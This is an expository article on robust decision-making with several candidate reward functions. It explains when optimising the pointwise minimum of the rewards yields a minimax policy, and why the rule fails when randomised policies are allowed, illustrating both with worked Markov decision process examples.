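# The Pointwise-Minimum Reward Rule and the Minimax Policy

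## What is the problem of choosing one policy for several reward functions?

The pointwise-minimum reward rule is a method for choosing how to act when a decision-maker has several candidate reward functions and knows only that one of them is correct. A reward function assigns a number to every action in every situation. Under the rule, the decision-maker scores each action in each situation by the lowest number that any candidate assigns it, then finds the policy, or way of acting, that does best on these scores. Decision theory has an older standard, the minimax policy, which is the policy whose lowest total reward across the candidates is as high as possible. The two agree in only some problems.

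### States, actions and return

The usual model for a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states (the situations that can arise), a finite set of actions, and a table of probabilities for the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the action taken there. A starting distribution gives the probability of starting in each state. A reward function $r$ gives a number $r(s,a)$ to each action $a$ taken in each state $s$.

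A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, given the current state. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) starts with a wider class of policies, which may also depend on every earlier state and action. He then proves that policies that depend only on the current state do just as well for the worst-case problem below. He also cautions that random policies can be hard to explain to practitioners, since a clinic that chooses treatments at random leaves part of the decision to a random number generator.

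The return of a policy is the total reward it earns in expectation. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value:

$$J(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\,\big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) instead sums undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps. It points out that a discount factor of $\gamma$ is equivalent to a probability of $1-\gamma$, at every step, of entering a state that the process never leaves.

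There is a second way to write the return, and most of the theory rests on it. At step $t$ the expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the probability of being in $s$ and taking $a$, times $r(s,a)$. Collect the terms for each state and action across all steps, and the probabilities add up to a single discounted count,

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a),$$

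which is the visit frequency of that state and action under $\pi$. The return is then

$$J(\pi, r) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a process begins in a start state, moves to a good state or a bad state, returns to the start state, and repeats this forever. Only the good state gives a reward, which is 1. Suppose that $\gamma = 1/2$ and that the policy always takes an action in the start state that is certain to lead to the good state. The policy is then in the start state at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, which gives a frequency of $1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + \dots = 4/3$. It is in the good state at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, which gives a frequency of $2/3$. The return is therefore $2/3 \times 1 = 2/3$. The two frequencies add up to 2, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$, as the frequencies of any policy must.

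The visit frequencies $\mu_\pi$ depend on the policy and the transition probabilities, but not on the reward function. The return multiplies these frequencies by the rewards and adds the results, so it is linear in the reward, and a policy's return under the average of two reward functions is the average of its two returns. The return is also linear in the visit frequencies. The frequencies that policies can achieve form a polytope, a flat-sided convex body, and each corner is achieved by a deterministic policy, one that never randomises. Any point in the polytope gives a policy when $\mu(s,a)$ is divided by the total frequency of state $s$. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so with a single reward function some deterministic policy is always optimal.

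### Where the candidates come from

The most straightforward source of several reward functions is a designer who is unsure what the right reward is. Eysenbach and Levine list this with two others: users who want different things in different interactions, and hidden facts, such as the illness causing a patient's symptoms. A physician who prescribes one drug after another until something works is acting under an unknown reward function. Changing users fit the problem less well, because the right function changes between interactions, rather than being fixed but unknown.

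Data can also be consistent with several candidate reward functions. In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) take the reward to be a weighted sum of state features, with unknown weights, and ask which weights are consistent with what the learner has seen. Sometimes the learner knows that a particular policy earned more than some threshold, which gives an inequality that the weights must satisfy. With a limited number of recorded runs, this inequality holds only with high probability. More often the evidence is an expert's behaviour. Huang and colleagues assume that the expert's return is within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return under the true reward function, and they keep every reward function for which this could be true. If there are several experts, who may work in quite different environments and may disagree, each contributes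 constraints, and the candidates are the functions that satisfy all of them.

This leaves a set of reward functions, usually an infinite one. If an expert was further from optimal than the margin $\varepsilon$ allows, the set may exclude the correct reward function, and guarantees that hold across the set then don't cover the correct one.

Huang and colleagues give a small case with two routes across a grid and two basic reward functions:

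| Route | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 | 70 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 |

The expert took the top route, and $\varepsilon$ is 25. Under the second function, the top route's return is 20 below the best return. That gap is smaller than $\varepsilon$, so the expert's choice does not rule that function out.

### Worst-case value and the game behind it

Write the candidates as $r_1, \dots, r_n$. The worst-case value of a policy is the lowest return it has under any of them, and a minimax policy is one whose worst-case value is as high as possible:

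$$W(\pi) = \min_i J(\pi, r_i), \qquad \pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi W(\pi).$$

On the grid, the top route has a worst-case value of 70 and the bottom route has one of 90, so the minimax policy takes the bottom route, although the expert took the top one. The name "minimax" comes from work on losses, where the aim is to minimise the maximum loss. Authors who work with rewards often call the same rule "maximin".

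The minimum in the definition is over whole returns, so one candidate reward function is right and applies at every state and step of the run. The definition also depends on where the process starts, whereas an ordinary decision process has a policy that is optimal from every starting state. Grand-Clément illustrates this with an example that reduces to two reward functions and two states, with one decision to make in whichever state comes up. In the first state, the sensible action gives a reward of 1 under the first function and 0 under the second. In the second state, a safe action gives 0 under both, and a risky one gives −1 under the first function and 1 under the second. If the process always starts in the second state, the minimax policy takes the safe action and has a worst-case value of 0. If a coin toss picks the starting state, always taking the safe action in the second state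 still has a worst-case value of 0, but taking the risky action there half the time gives an expected return of $1/4$ under both functions. The risky action helps because it gives a positive reward under the second function, which gives no reward in the first state.

Eysenbach and Levine describe the problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A policy player picks the policy, and a reward player picks the reward function that will score it. The theory of such games goes back to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games of strategy. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, recounts that von Neumann took a strategy to be a complete plan for every situation a player might meet, which is what a policy is, and proved that "Max Min = Min Max" for two-player zero-sum games. The statistician Abraham Wald applied the idea to decisions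 under uncertainty. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he dates his first study of minimax solutions to 1939 and his recognition of the link with games to 1945. In Wald's version, the opponent is Nature, which picks the true probability distribution, and the experimenter does not know the choice.

Wald treated Nature as the experimenter's opponent, but he wrote that "We can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the experimenter's losses, and said only that it was "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. He thought the minimax solution seemed reasonable when the experimenter has no probabilities for the possible truths, or does not know them. Eysenbach and Levine argue that even if nobody is working against the decision-maker, the outcome of the game is a bound on how badly things can go. That bound is not necessarily the right thing to optimise. Someone who trusts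 a set of probabilities over the candidate reward functions can maximise the average return instead, and someone who minds missed opportunities can consider regret, the gap between a policy's return under a reward function and the best return possible under it.

### The minimax theorem

Suppose the reward player may also choose a mixture of the candidates, $r_\lambda = \sum_i \lambda_i r_i$, where the weights $\lambda_i$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. By linearity, a policy's return under the mixture is the weighted average of its returns under the candidates. This average is never below the smallest of those returns, so allowing mixtures doesn't change the worst-case value of any fixed policy.

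Half of the theorem follows at once. Fix any weights and any policy. The policy's worst-case value is at most its return under the mixture, which is at most the best return anyone could get under that mixture. So every mixture sets a ceiling on what any policy can guarantee. The other half, which is von Neumann's contribution, is that the lowest of these ceilings can actually be reached:

$$\max_\pi \min_i J(\pi, r_i) \;=\; \min_\lambda \max_\pi J(\pi, r_\lambda).$$

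The best worst-case value equals the lowest optimal return over all mixtures of the candidates. A weighting that attains this minimum is a least favourable mixture. Wald called this a "least favorable a priori distribution" because the weights act as prior probabilities on the candidates.

On the grid, if the first reward function has weight $\lambda$, the top route earns $70 + 30\lambda$ and the bottom route earns 90. The better route therefore earns at least 90, and exactly 90 when $\lambda$ is at most $2/3$. This minimum of 90 equals the worst-case value of the bottom route. Every $\lambda$ up to $2/3$ gives a least favourable mixture, so a problem can have many of them.

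The right-hand side must include mixtures for the two sides to be equal in general. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has one state, which repeats forever, and two actions. Under one candidate the first action has reward 1 and the second has reward 0, and under the other candidate the rewards are swapped. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best return for either candidate alone is 10. But the most a single policy can guarantee under both candidates is 5, by choosing each action half the time. Under the equal mixture, both actions have reward $1/2$, so the best return is also 5.

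Grand-Clément's statement of the theorem covers any set of reward functions that is convex and compact, meaning that it contains all averages of its members, is bounded, and includes its edges. A finite list doesn't contain the averages of its members, so the weights have to supply them. Without some such condition, the equality can fail. In Wald's counterexample, each player names a positive whole number and the larger number wins. If one player commits to a number, or to a lottery over numbers, the other can almost certainly win by naming a large enough one, so the advantage goes to whoever chooses second. Having finitely many states, actions and candidates, with discounting, prevents this failure.

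Wald also gave a test for a solution. If a policy is optimal for some mixture, and its worst-case value is as high as its return under that mixture, then the policy is a minimax policy and the mixture is least favourable. The test works because no policy's worst-case value can exceed the optimal return under any mixture. Being optimal for the least favourable mixture is not enough to make a policy minimax. In the two-action example, always taking the first action is optimal for that mixture, with a return of 5, but its worst-case value is 0.

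### What the decision-maker sees

Tossing a coin at every step may seem strange in this example, because observing one reward would reveal which candidate is right, and the decision-maker could then collect 1 at every step. Grand-Clément calculates the return from trying an action at random, observing its reward, and then keeping to the better action. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this return is $0.5 + 9 = 9.5$, nearly double the 5 that coin tossing guarantees.

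The minimax problem as defined above does not let policies depend on past rewards. They can respond only to states and, in the wider class, to past states and actions. This assumption is natural for a designer who must choose a policy before anyone knows which reward function is right, but it would be unreasonable for a casino player who sees each payout. It also matters less than the example suggests when the set of candidate reward functions includes all averages of its members. The reward player can then pick the function that gives a reward of $1/2$ for both actions, and observing the rewards doesn't help because neither action is better. Grand-Clément proves more generally that when the set of reward functions is convex and compact, a decision-maker who sees every reward can guarantee no more than one who sees none.

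### An example with three actions

The pointwise-minimum rule and the minimax policy can differ even in a smaller problem with one state, one decision, three actions and two candidate reward functions.

| Action | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

With a single decision, discounting has no effect, and the visit frequency of an action is the probability that the policy takes it. A policy that takes actions A, B and C with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ has a return of $10p_A + 3p_C$ under the first reward function and $10p_B + 3p_C$ under the second.

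## What is the pointwise-minimum rule, and when is it exact?

In the example above, the lowest reward across the two candidates is 0 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C. The pointwise-minimum rule uses only these numbers. C has the highest, so the pointwise-minimum policy always takes C and earns 3 whichever reward function is right.

In any decision process the rule has two steps. The decision-maker first builds a new reward function, the pointwise minimum of the candidates,

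$$m(s,a) = \min_i r_i(s,a),$$

and then finds a policy that is optimal for it, as if $m$ were the correct reward function:

$$\pi_m \in \arg\max_\pi J(\pi, m).$$

The function $m$ is often not one of the candidates. In the example, it gives 0, 0 and 3 to the three actions, and neither candidate gives 0 to both A and B. The definition also covers infinite sets of candidates, as long as each state and action has a lowest reward. Huang and colleagues consider rewards that are weighted sums of features, where the unknown weights satisfy linear inequalities. In that setting, finding $m$ takes one small linear program for each state and action. Adding averages of the candidates to the set doesn't change $m$, because an average is never below the lowest number in it.

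### Why the rule is attractive

The minimax policy maximises a minimum, and Eysenbach and Levine note that such saddle-point problems are typically hard to solve, because the best policy depends on the reward player's choice and the reward player's choice depends on the policy. The pointwise-minimum rule needs no reward player. Once the decision-maker has $m$, the candidates play no further part, and what remains is an ordinary decision process with one reward function. Its optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation

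$$v(s) = \max_a \Big[\, m(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big],$$

where $v(s)$ is the best return under $m$ from state $s$ and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that $s'$ comes next. Starting from any guess for $v$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly shrinks the largest error by a factor of at least $\gamma$ each time. Grand-Clément proves that taking a maximising action in every state then gives a policy that never randomises and is optimal from every starting state.

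The rule therefore appears in the literature mainly as an easy method to try. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) uses it as a baseline for a new method in reinforcement learning (RL), where a program learns a policy from rewards. The paper describes the rule as "quite simple and intuitive", although it did poorly in the experiment.

The rule gives the same policy for every starting state, which is convenient but means that it can't be right in general. In Grand-Clément's two-state example, the lowest reward in the second state is −1 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one, so the pointwise-minimum policy takes the safe action there wherever the process starts. But the minimax policy sometimes takes the risky action if a coin toss picks the starting state.

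### A lower bound for every policy

The rule does come with a guarantee, and the proof is short. At every state and action, $m(s,a) \le r_i(s,a)$ for each candidate $i$. The visit frequency $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is a sum of discounted probabilities, so it is never negative, and multiplying both sides by it preserves the inequality. Adding up over all states and actions gives

$$J(\pi, m) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, m(s,a) \;\le\; \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, r_i(s,a) = J(\pi, r_i).$$

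This holds for every candidate, including the one under which the policy does worst, so

$$J(\pi, m) \le W(\pi).$$

A policy's return under $m$ is a lower bound on its return under whichever candidate reward is correct. The argument does not assume that the policy is optimal for $m$, so someone who solves the problem only approximately still has a valid bound, as long as they calculate the return under $m$ of the policy they actually have. The argument also covers randomized policies, policies that depend on past states and actions, and undiscounted problems with a fixed number of steps.

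Any reward function that is nowhere above any candidate would give a floor in the same way. The pointwise minimum is the highest function of this kind, so its floor is the best of them. It can still be too low. The gap between a policy's worst-case value and its return under $m$ is

$$W(\pi) - J(\pi, m) = \min_i \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\,\big[r_i(s,a) - m(s,a)\big].$$

Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so the gap is zero only if a single candidate equals $m$ at every state and action the policy reaches. If one candidate is lowest at some of those state-action pairs and another is lowest at the rest, the policy's return under $m$ combines bad outcomes that cannot occur together.

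### Promised value, worst-case value and minimax value

Anyone using the rule should keep three numbers apart. The *promised value* is the best return under $m$, which is what the calculation reports. The *worst-case value of the pointwise-minimum policy* is the lowest return that this policy really has under any candidate. The *minimax value* is the highest worst-case value that any policy has. They always come in this order:

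$$\max_\pi J(\pi, m) \;\le\; W(\pi_m) \;\le\; \max_\pi W(\pi).$$

The left-hand inequality is the lower bound above, applied to $\pi_m$. The right-hand one holds because $\pi_m$ is one of the policies over which the maximum runs. Both can be strict:

| Problem | Promised value | Worst-case value of the policy | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions A, B and C, with C paying 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Two rooms in a row, no choices | 0 | 1 | 1 |
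| Two actions with swapped rewards, always taking the first | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In the A, B, C problem, the promise is accurate but the policy is not the best one, because tossing a coin between A and B has a higher worst-case value of 5.

The two-room problem has the opposite fault. The process passes through one room and then the other with no decisions to make, so the only policy is trivially minimax. One candidate assigns a reward of 1 to the first room and 0 to the second, and the other does the reverse. The lowest reward in each room is 0, so the promised value is 0, although the total is 1 under both candidates. "Exact" can thus mean that the rule finds a minimax policy or that it also finds the minimax value. If the promised value equals the minimax value, the policy must also be minimax, by the chain of inequalities. But the two-room problem shows that the rule can find a minimax policy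 without finding the minimax value.

The last row is Grand-Clément's repeated choice between two actions, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Both actions have a lowest reward of 0, so every policy is optimal for $m$, and the rule ranks choosing evenly between the actions the same as always taking the first. When $m$ has several optimal policies, it is worth calculating the worst-case value of more than one.

That calculation takes little compute. With a finite list of candidates, the policy's visit frequencies are enough to find its return under each one. The lowest of these returns is a lower bound on the minimax value, at least as good as the promised value and sometimes much better. For an upper bound, the decision-maker can pick any mixture of the candidates and solve the ordinary problem for it. In the A, B, C problem, the equal mixture gives 5 to A, 5 to B and 3 to C, so the minimax value lies between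 3 and 5. Finding both bounds requires solving only two ordinary problems, and if the bounds are equal, the policy is minimax.

Eysenbach and Levine derive the same chain of inequalities for their own method. They also replace the candidates with a single reward function $r^*$, but they add a bonus for the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. With finitely many actions, their condition on $r^*$ is that

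$$\sum_a e^{\,r^*(s,a) - r_i(s,a)} \le 1$$

in every state and for every candidate. No single term of the sum can then exceed 1, so $r^*$ is nowhere above any candidate and hence nowhere above $m$. The entropy bonus compensates for the lower rewards, and it favours policies that randomise, which optimising $m$ never does except by breaking ties.

### The problem that the rule solves exactly

The lower bound is loose when different candidates are lowest in different places. It would be tight if the reward player could combine the candidates, and there is a minimax problem that allows this.

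A set of reward functions is rectangular if the reward of each state-action pair can vary independently of all the others. The name comes from rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, where choosing one coordinate does not restrict the other. Most lists of candidates are not rectangular. In the A, B, C problem, for example, a reward of 10 for A always comes with a reward of 0 for B.

Any list can be enlarged until it is rectangular. For each state and action, take the rewards that the candidates give it, and admit every reward function that picks one of these rewards for each state and action. Call the result $\hat R$. It is the smallest rectangular set that contains the candidates, because any other such set must allow all the same combinations. In the A, B, C problem, A can have reward 10 or 0, B can have reward 10 or 0, and C always has reward 3, so the two candidates grow to four:

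| Reward function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Second candidate | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Added | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Added, equal to $m$ | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Two candidates that differ at every state-action pair in a process with 10 states and 4 actions produce $2^{40}$ functions, or about a trillion.

For every policy, the lowest return over the enlarged set is exactly its return under the pointwise minimum:

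$$\min_{r \in \hat R} J(\pi, r) = J(\pi, m).$$

To prove this, note that $m$ belongs to $\hat R$, since it picks the lowest available reward at every state and action. The lowest return over $\hat R$ is therefore at most $J(\pi,m)$. No function in $\hat R$ is below $m$ anywhere, so by the argument for the lower bound, none gives a return below $J(\pi,m)$. The lowest return over $\hat R$ therefore equals $J(\pi,m)$ for every policy $\pi$, so the same policies maximise both, and the pointwise-minimum rule is an exact minimax method for the enlarged set.

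The rule finds the best policy against a reward player who can switch candidates at every state and action. Letting this player choose again at every step leaves the policy's expected total at $J(\pi, m)$. Rewards don't affect which state comes next, so the player's best choice is always the candidate that gives the lowest reward for the current state and action. In the decision-maker's actual problem, however, one candidate is correct throughout.

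Similar results exist for other ways of choosing the worst case piece by piece. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (*Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2024) study uncertain transition probabilities instead of uncertain rewards. They prove that taking the minimum separately for each state and action gives the worst case over the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (*Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, 2023) study uncertain rewards but take the minimum state by state, as if the reward player could switch candidates between states but not between actions in one state. They find that this also solves the problem for an enlarged set, and warn that in a large state space this set can be much bigger than the original and the resulting policy too cautious.

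Giving the reward player more freedom to switch candidates can only lower the worst-case value. Switching at every state and action gives the lowest value, switching only between states gives a value at least as high, and keeping one candidate throughout gives the true worst-case value, which is at least as high again. The A, B, C problem has only one state, so a player who can switch only between states is no freer than one who must keep a single candidate, and a coin toss between A and B still earns 5 on average. A player who can also switch between actions sees how the coin lands and applies the candidate that gives 0 for the chosen action, so the coin toss earns 0.

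In the literature, "rectangular" often describes sets that are independent only across states. These sets are called "s-rectangular", while sets that are independent across both states and actions are called "sa-rectangular" or "(s,a)-rectangular". The pointwise-minimum theorem requires independence across both.

### An example with a budget of errors

How much the enlargement matters depends on the shape of the original set. Gadot and colleagues consider a best-guess reward function $r_0$ and every reward function within a distance $\alpha$ of it. If distance means the largest difference at any state and action, each reward can differ from its best guess by up to $\alpha$ regardless of the others, so the set is rectangular. If distance means the square root of the sum of squared differences, a larger difference at one state and action reduces how much the other rewards can differ, so the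 set is not rectangular.

The pointwise minimum is the same for both sets. Even with a budget, the reward player can use all of it on any one state and action, so the lowest possible reward there is $r_0(s,a) - \alpha$. The function $m$ therefore equals $r_0 - \alpha$ everywhere. This lowers every policy's return by the same amount, $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, so the pointwise-minimum policy is an optimal policy for the best guess.

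For the rectangular set this is correct, since no policy can reduce its exposure. With a budget, Gadot and colleagues prove that the worst-case value is

$$W(\pi) = J(\pi, r_0) - \alpha \sqrt{\sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)^2},$$

because the reward player lowers the reward most where the policy goes most often. Take $\gamma = 0.9$, so that the visit frequencies add up to 10. A policy that always stays at one state and action has a single frequency of 10 and loses $10\alpha$ in the worst case. A policy that divides its time equally among 100 states and actions has frequencies of $0.1$ and loses only $\alpha$. The return under $m$ shows a loss of $10\alpha$ for both, which removes any reason to spread the visits out.

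### Cases where the policy is minimax

The rule is exact if one candidate is lowest everywhere. Then $m$ is that candidate, every policy does worst under it, and the minimax problem reduces to optimising that one reward. This can happen when a designer knows everything except the size of a penalty. If the penalty for some action might be 1, 5 or 20, the candidate with a penalty of 20 is never higher than the others, so optimising it gives the minimax policy. Eysenbach and Levine make the related observation that adding reward functions that are at least as high everywhere as one already in the set never changes a policy's worst-case value.

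The rule is also exact if the set is already rectangular, because enlarging it then adds nothing. The set is rectangular if the designer has a separate margin of error for every reward and the errors are unconnected. A rectangular set contains its own pointwise minimum, so, as with the unknown fine, one member is lowest everywhere.

The formula for the gap shows that nothing weaker will do if the return under $m$ is to equal the worst-case value for every policy. Consider a policy that takes every action in every state with some positive frequency. Its gap is zero only if a single candidate equals $m$ everywhere. So the two quantities agree for all policies when $m$ is itself a candidate, and otherwise they differ at least for the policies that try everything. (This assumes that the process can reach every state.)

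Even when $m$ is not a candidate, the rule finds a minimax policy if there is only one decision, in a known state, and the decision-maker may not randomise. A policy is then a single action $a$, and its worst-case value is $\min_i r_i(a)$, which is the definition of $m(a)$. An action that maximises $m$ therefore has the highest worst-case value, whatever the candidates are. In the A, B, C problem, C is the best action for someone who can't randomise, since A and B both have a worst-case value of 0. A clinic that has to defend each choice of treatment may be unable to randomise.

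The same reasoning applies to the grid of Huang and colleagues if the decision-maker treats each route as one action. The rule then picks the bottom route, as the minimax policy does. This calculation takes the minimum over a route's total. Taking the minimum separately at every square can give a result far from that total, as the example with two rooms shows.

Randomising sometimes has no value, even when it is allowed. Suppose again that there is one decision in a known state, but that the action is now a number or a list of numbers, that any average of possible actions is also possible, and that each candidate is concave in the action. A concave function bends downwards, so its average over several points is never higher than its value at the average point. Replacing a random choice with its average action $\bar a$ therefore never lowers the expected return under any candidate. This means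 the worst-case value of the random choice is at most $m(\bar a)$, so no random choice is better than the best single action, which the rule finds.

For example, suppose that the action is a dial setting between 0 and 2, and that the ideal setting is either 0 or 2, with a loss equal to the square of the error. The candidates are

$$r_1(a) = -a^2, \qquad r_2(a) = -(a-2)^2.$$

The pointwise minimum equals the second function below $a = 1$, where it rises, and the first function above $a = 1$, where it falls. It therefore peaks at $a = 1$, where both functions equal −1. Choosing 0 or 2 by a coin toss is worse, with an expected reward of −2 under both functions. If the dial had only the settings 0 and 2, the rule would no longer be safe, because both settings have a lowest reward of −4 and the coin toss would be the best policy available.

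### A test for any problem

These conditions are sufficient, but the rule can find a minimax policy when none of them holds. To check a particular policy, first find the candidates under which it has its lowest return. The policy is minimax if and only if some mixture of those candidates makes it optimal. In symbols, there must be weights $\lambda_i$, adding up to 1, such that

$$\lambda_i > 0 \ \text{ only if } \ J(\pi, r_i) = W(\pi), \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', r_\lambda).$$

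This is an easier-to-apply form of Wald's test from earlier. If such weights exist, the policy's return under the mixture is an average of numbers that all equal $W(\pi)$, so it also equals $W(\pi)$ and the policy passes the test.

The other direction uses the minimax theorem, which implies that the best return under a least favourable mixture equals the worst-case return of a minimax policy. The policy's return under the mixture is at least its worst-case return and at most the best return. Since these bounds are equal, the policy is optimal for the mixture. Its weighted average return also equals its lowest return, which is possible only if all the weight is on candidates that give the lowest return. Eysenbach and Levine derive the optimality part by calculus. The two-action example showed that optimality alone is not enough, so the test also restricts where the weight can go.

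Now let C pay 6 instead of 3 in the A, B, C problem. The pointwise-minimum policy takes C, and its return is 6 under both candidates, so both may have weight. With weight $\lambda$ on the first candidate, A earns $10\lambda$, B earns $10(1-\lambda)$ and C earns 6. C is optimal if

$$10\lambda \le 6 \quad\text{and}\quad 10(1-\lambda) \le 6,$$

which holds for every $\lambda$ between $0.4$ and $0.6$. The policy passes, and the minimax value is 6. None of the earlier conditions applies here, since neither candidate is lowest everywhere and the decision-maker is free to randomise over three separate actions.

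If C's reward is 3, the weight would have to be at most $0.3$ and at least $0.7$, which is impossible, so always taking C is not minimax. For a general reward $c$, both inequalities can hold only if $c$ is at least 5. The pointwise-minimum policy takes C whenever $c$ is above 0, so it is wrong for every $c$ between 0 and 5.

The test works the same way in longer problems, with one inequality on the weights for each competing deterministic policy. It is often simpler, because a policy rarely has exactly the same return under two candidates. If only one candidate gives the policy its lowest return, all the weight must go on that candidate, and the test is whether the policy is optimal for it.

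This means that a small change in the rewards can make the rule inexact. Suppose that C gives a reward of 6 under the first reward function and $5.9$ under the second. The policy that always takes C now does worst under the second function alone, where B gives 10, so it fails the test. But it is still close to optimal, since taking B about once in a hundred times only raises the worst-case value from $5.9$ to about $5.94$, the highest any policy can achieve.

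## Why does the rule fail when a policy can randomise?

In the A, B, C problem, where C pays 3, the rule secures 3 and a coin toss between A and B secures 5. A little algebra shows that nothing beats the coin toss. A policy's two returns are $10p_A + 3p_C$ and $10p_B + 3p_C$. The lower of two numbers is never above their average, and since $p_A + p_B = 1 - p_C$, the average here is

$$\tfrac12\big[(10p_A + 3p_C) + (10p_B + 3p_C)\big] = 5(p_A + p_B) + 3p_C = 5 - 2p_C.$$

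So no policy has a worst-case value above $5 - 2p_C$, and a policy reaches this bound only if it gives A and B equal chances. The best policy therefore has $p_C = 0$ and takes A on heads and B on tails.

The pointwise minimum gives the three actions 0, 0 and 3, so the return of the same policy under it is $3p_C$. This goes up as $p_C$ goes up, while the true guarantee goes down:

| Policy | Return under the pointwise minimum | Worst-case value |
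|---|---|---|
| Fair coin between A and B | 0 | 5 |
| Each action with probability 1/3 | 1 | 4.33 |
| C half the time, otherwise a fair coin | 1.5 | 4 |
| Always C | 3 | 3 |

The pointwise minimum ranks policies that give A and B equal chances in exactly the reverse of the correct order. Picking one of the three actions at random would do better than following the rule. A coin flip between A and B has a worst-case value above 3 whenever the probability of A is between 0.3 and 0.7.

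### A choice that is worse under both candidates

A cautious policy usually gives up some return under one candidate reward function to gain some under another. The rule picks C even though C offers no such gain. The coin toss earns 2 more than C under both candidates, and therefore 2 more under any weighted average of them.

A random combination of A and B has a higher return than C under both reward functions, even though A alone is worse than C under the second and B alone is worse than C under the first. More generally, when there are finitely many actions and candidate reward functions, if an action is not optimal for any mixture of the candidates, then some random combination of the other actions has a higher return under every candidate. The earlier test on the weights showed that C is such an action when it has a reward of 3.

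The mistake comes from the order of two operations. For a single decision, where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of taking action $a$, the lower bound from earlier becomes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, \min_i r_i(a) \;\le\; \min_i \sum_a \pi(a)\, r_i(a).$$

The left-hand side is the policy's return under the pointwise minimum, which takes each action's lowest reward before averaging over the actions. In the coin toss, A's lowest reward is 0, from the second function, and B's is 0, from the first, so the average is 0, although no candidate function gives 0 for both actions. The right-hand side is the policy's worst-case value, which averages within each reward function before taking the minimum. Each function gives 10 for one action and 0 for the other, so both averages are 5, and so is the minimum. The pointwise minimum gives a lower value because it discards both 10s before they can offset the 0s.

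The left-hand side is a weighted average of the actions' scores, so randomising can't raise it above the best single score. The right-hand side is the lowest of several such averages, and a policy that mixes actions can maximise it.

The size of the loss depends on C's reward, $c$. If a policy chooses C with probability $p_C$ and gives A and B equal chances, its worst-case value is $5 + (c-5)p_C$. When $c$ is between 0 and 5, the rule picks the wrong policy and therefore loses $5 - c$ in worst-case value. The loss is 2 when $c = 3$, 1 when $c = 4$, and zero when $c = 5$.

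At the other extreme, if C pays a penny, the rule guarantees only a penny when 5 was available. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) gives a similar example, in which only a limited number of rewards can fall below their best guesses. Choosing between two actions with a fair coin guarantees an expected reward of $1/2$. No policy without randomisation guarantees more than 0, so no fixed multiple of its guarantee can match the coin's $1/2$.

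### Does the coin toss protect anyone?

The coin toss guarantees 5 only in expectation. A person who tosses the coin once gets either 10 or 0, with equal probability, whichever reward function is correct. C gives 3 for certain, so someone who needs at least 3 to survive should take C.

Whether this counts against the coin toss depends on what the rewards measure. Decision theorists usually work with utilities, which are scaled so that an even chance of 10 or 0 is exactly as good as 5 for certain. Utilities therefore already include the dislike of ending with 0, and subtracting it again would count it twice. Sums of money do not include it, so the result can change if the rewards are in pounds. If the value of money to this person is its square root, for example, C is worth $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ and the coin toss $\tfrac12\sqrt{10} \approx 1.58$. C is then better under both functions, and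 the rule finds the minimax policy when applied to the square roots.

Timing is a more serious difficulty. If the opponent picks the reward function after seeing the coin land, the coin toss earns 0, and the rule is exactly right for a one-step choice.

Eysenbach and Levine use rock-paper-scissors to explain why random policies are harder to exploit. A player who always chooses rock will keep losing to paper. But choosing at random protects a player only if both players show their hands at the same time. An opponent who sees the player's hand first can always beat it, even if it was chosen at random.

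So the decision-maker has to ask whether the reward can respond to the result of the coin toss. A competitor who sets prices after seeing a firm's product can respond, but when a physician tosses a coin between two drugs, the patient already has the illness and the result can't change it. The coin likewise has no influence on which reward function is correct in the minimax problem.

Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion Making under Uncertainty*, build this condition into their model. Their randomising device is independent of every uncertain factor in the problem, so even the most adverse probability distribution cannot depend on the device's outcome. They study when a random decision beats every fixed one for a decision-maker who uses a risk measure, a single number for how bad an uncertain outcome is. When the probabilities are known, fixed decisions are good enough if the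 risk measure is convex and so is the set of possible decisions, meaning that any average of two possible decisions is also possible. When the probabilities are uncertain, they can construct, for every risk measure that is averse to this uncertainty and satisfies a mild continuity condition, a problem in which some random decision is strictly better than every fixed one.

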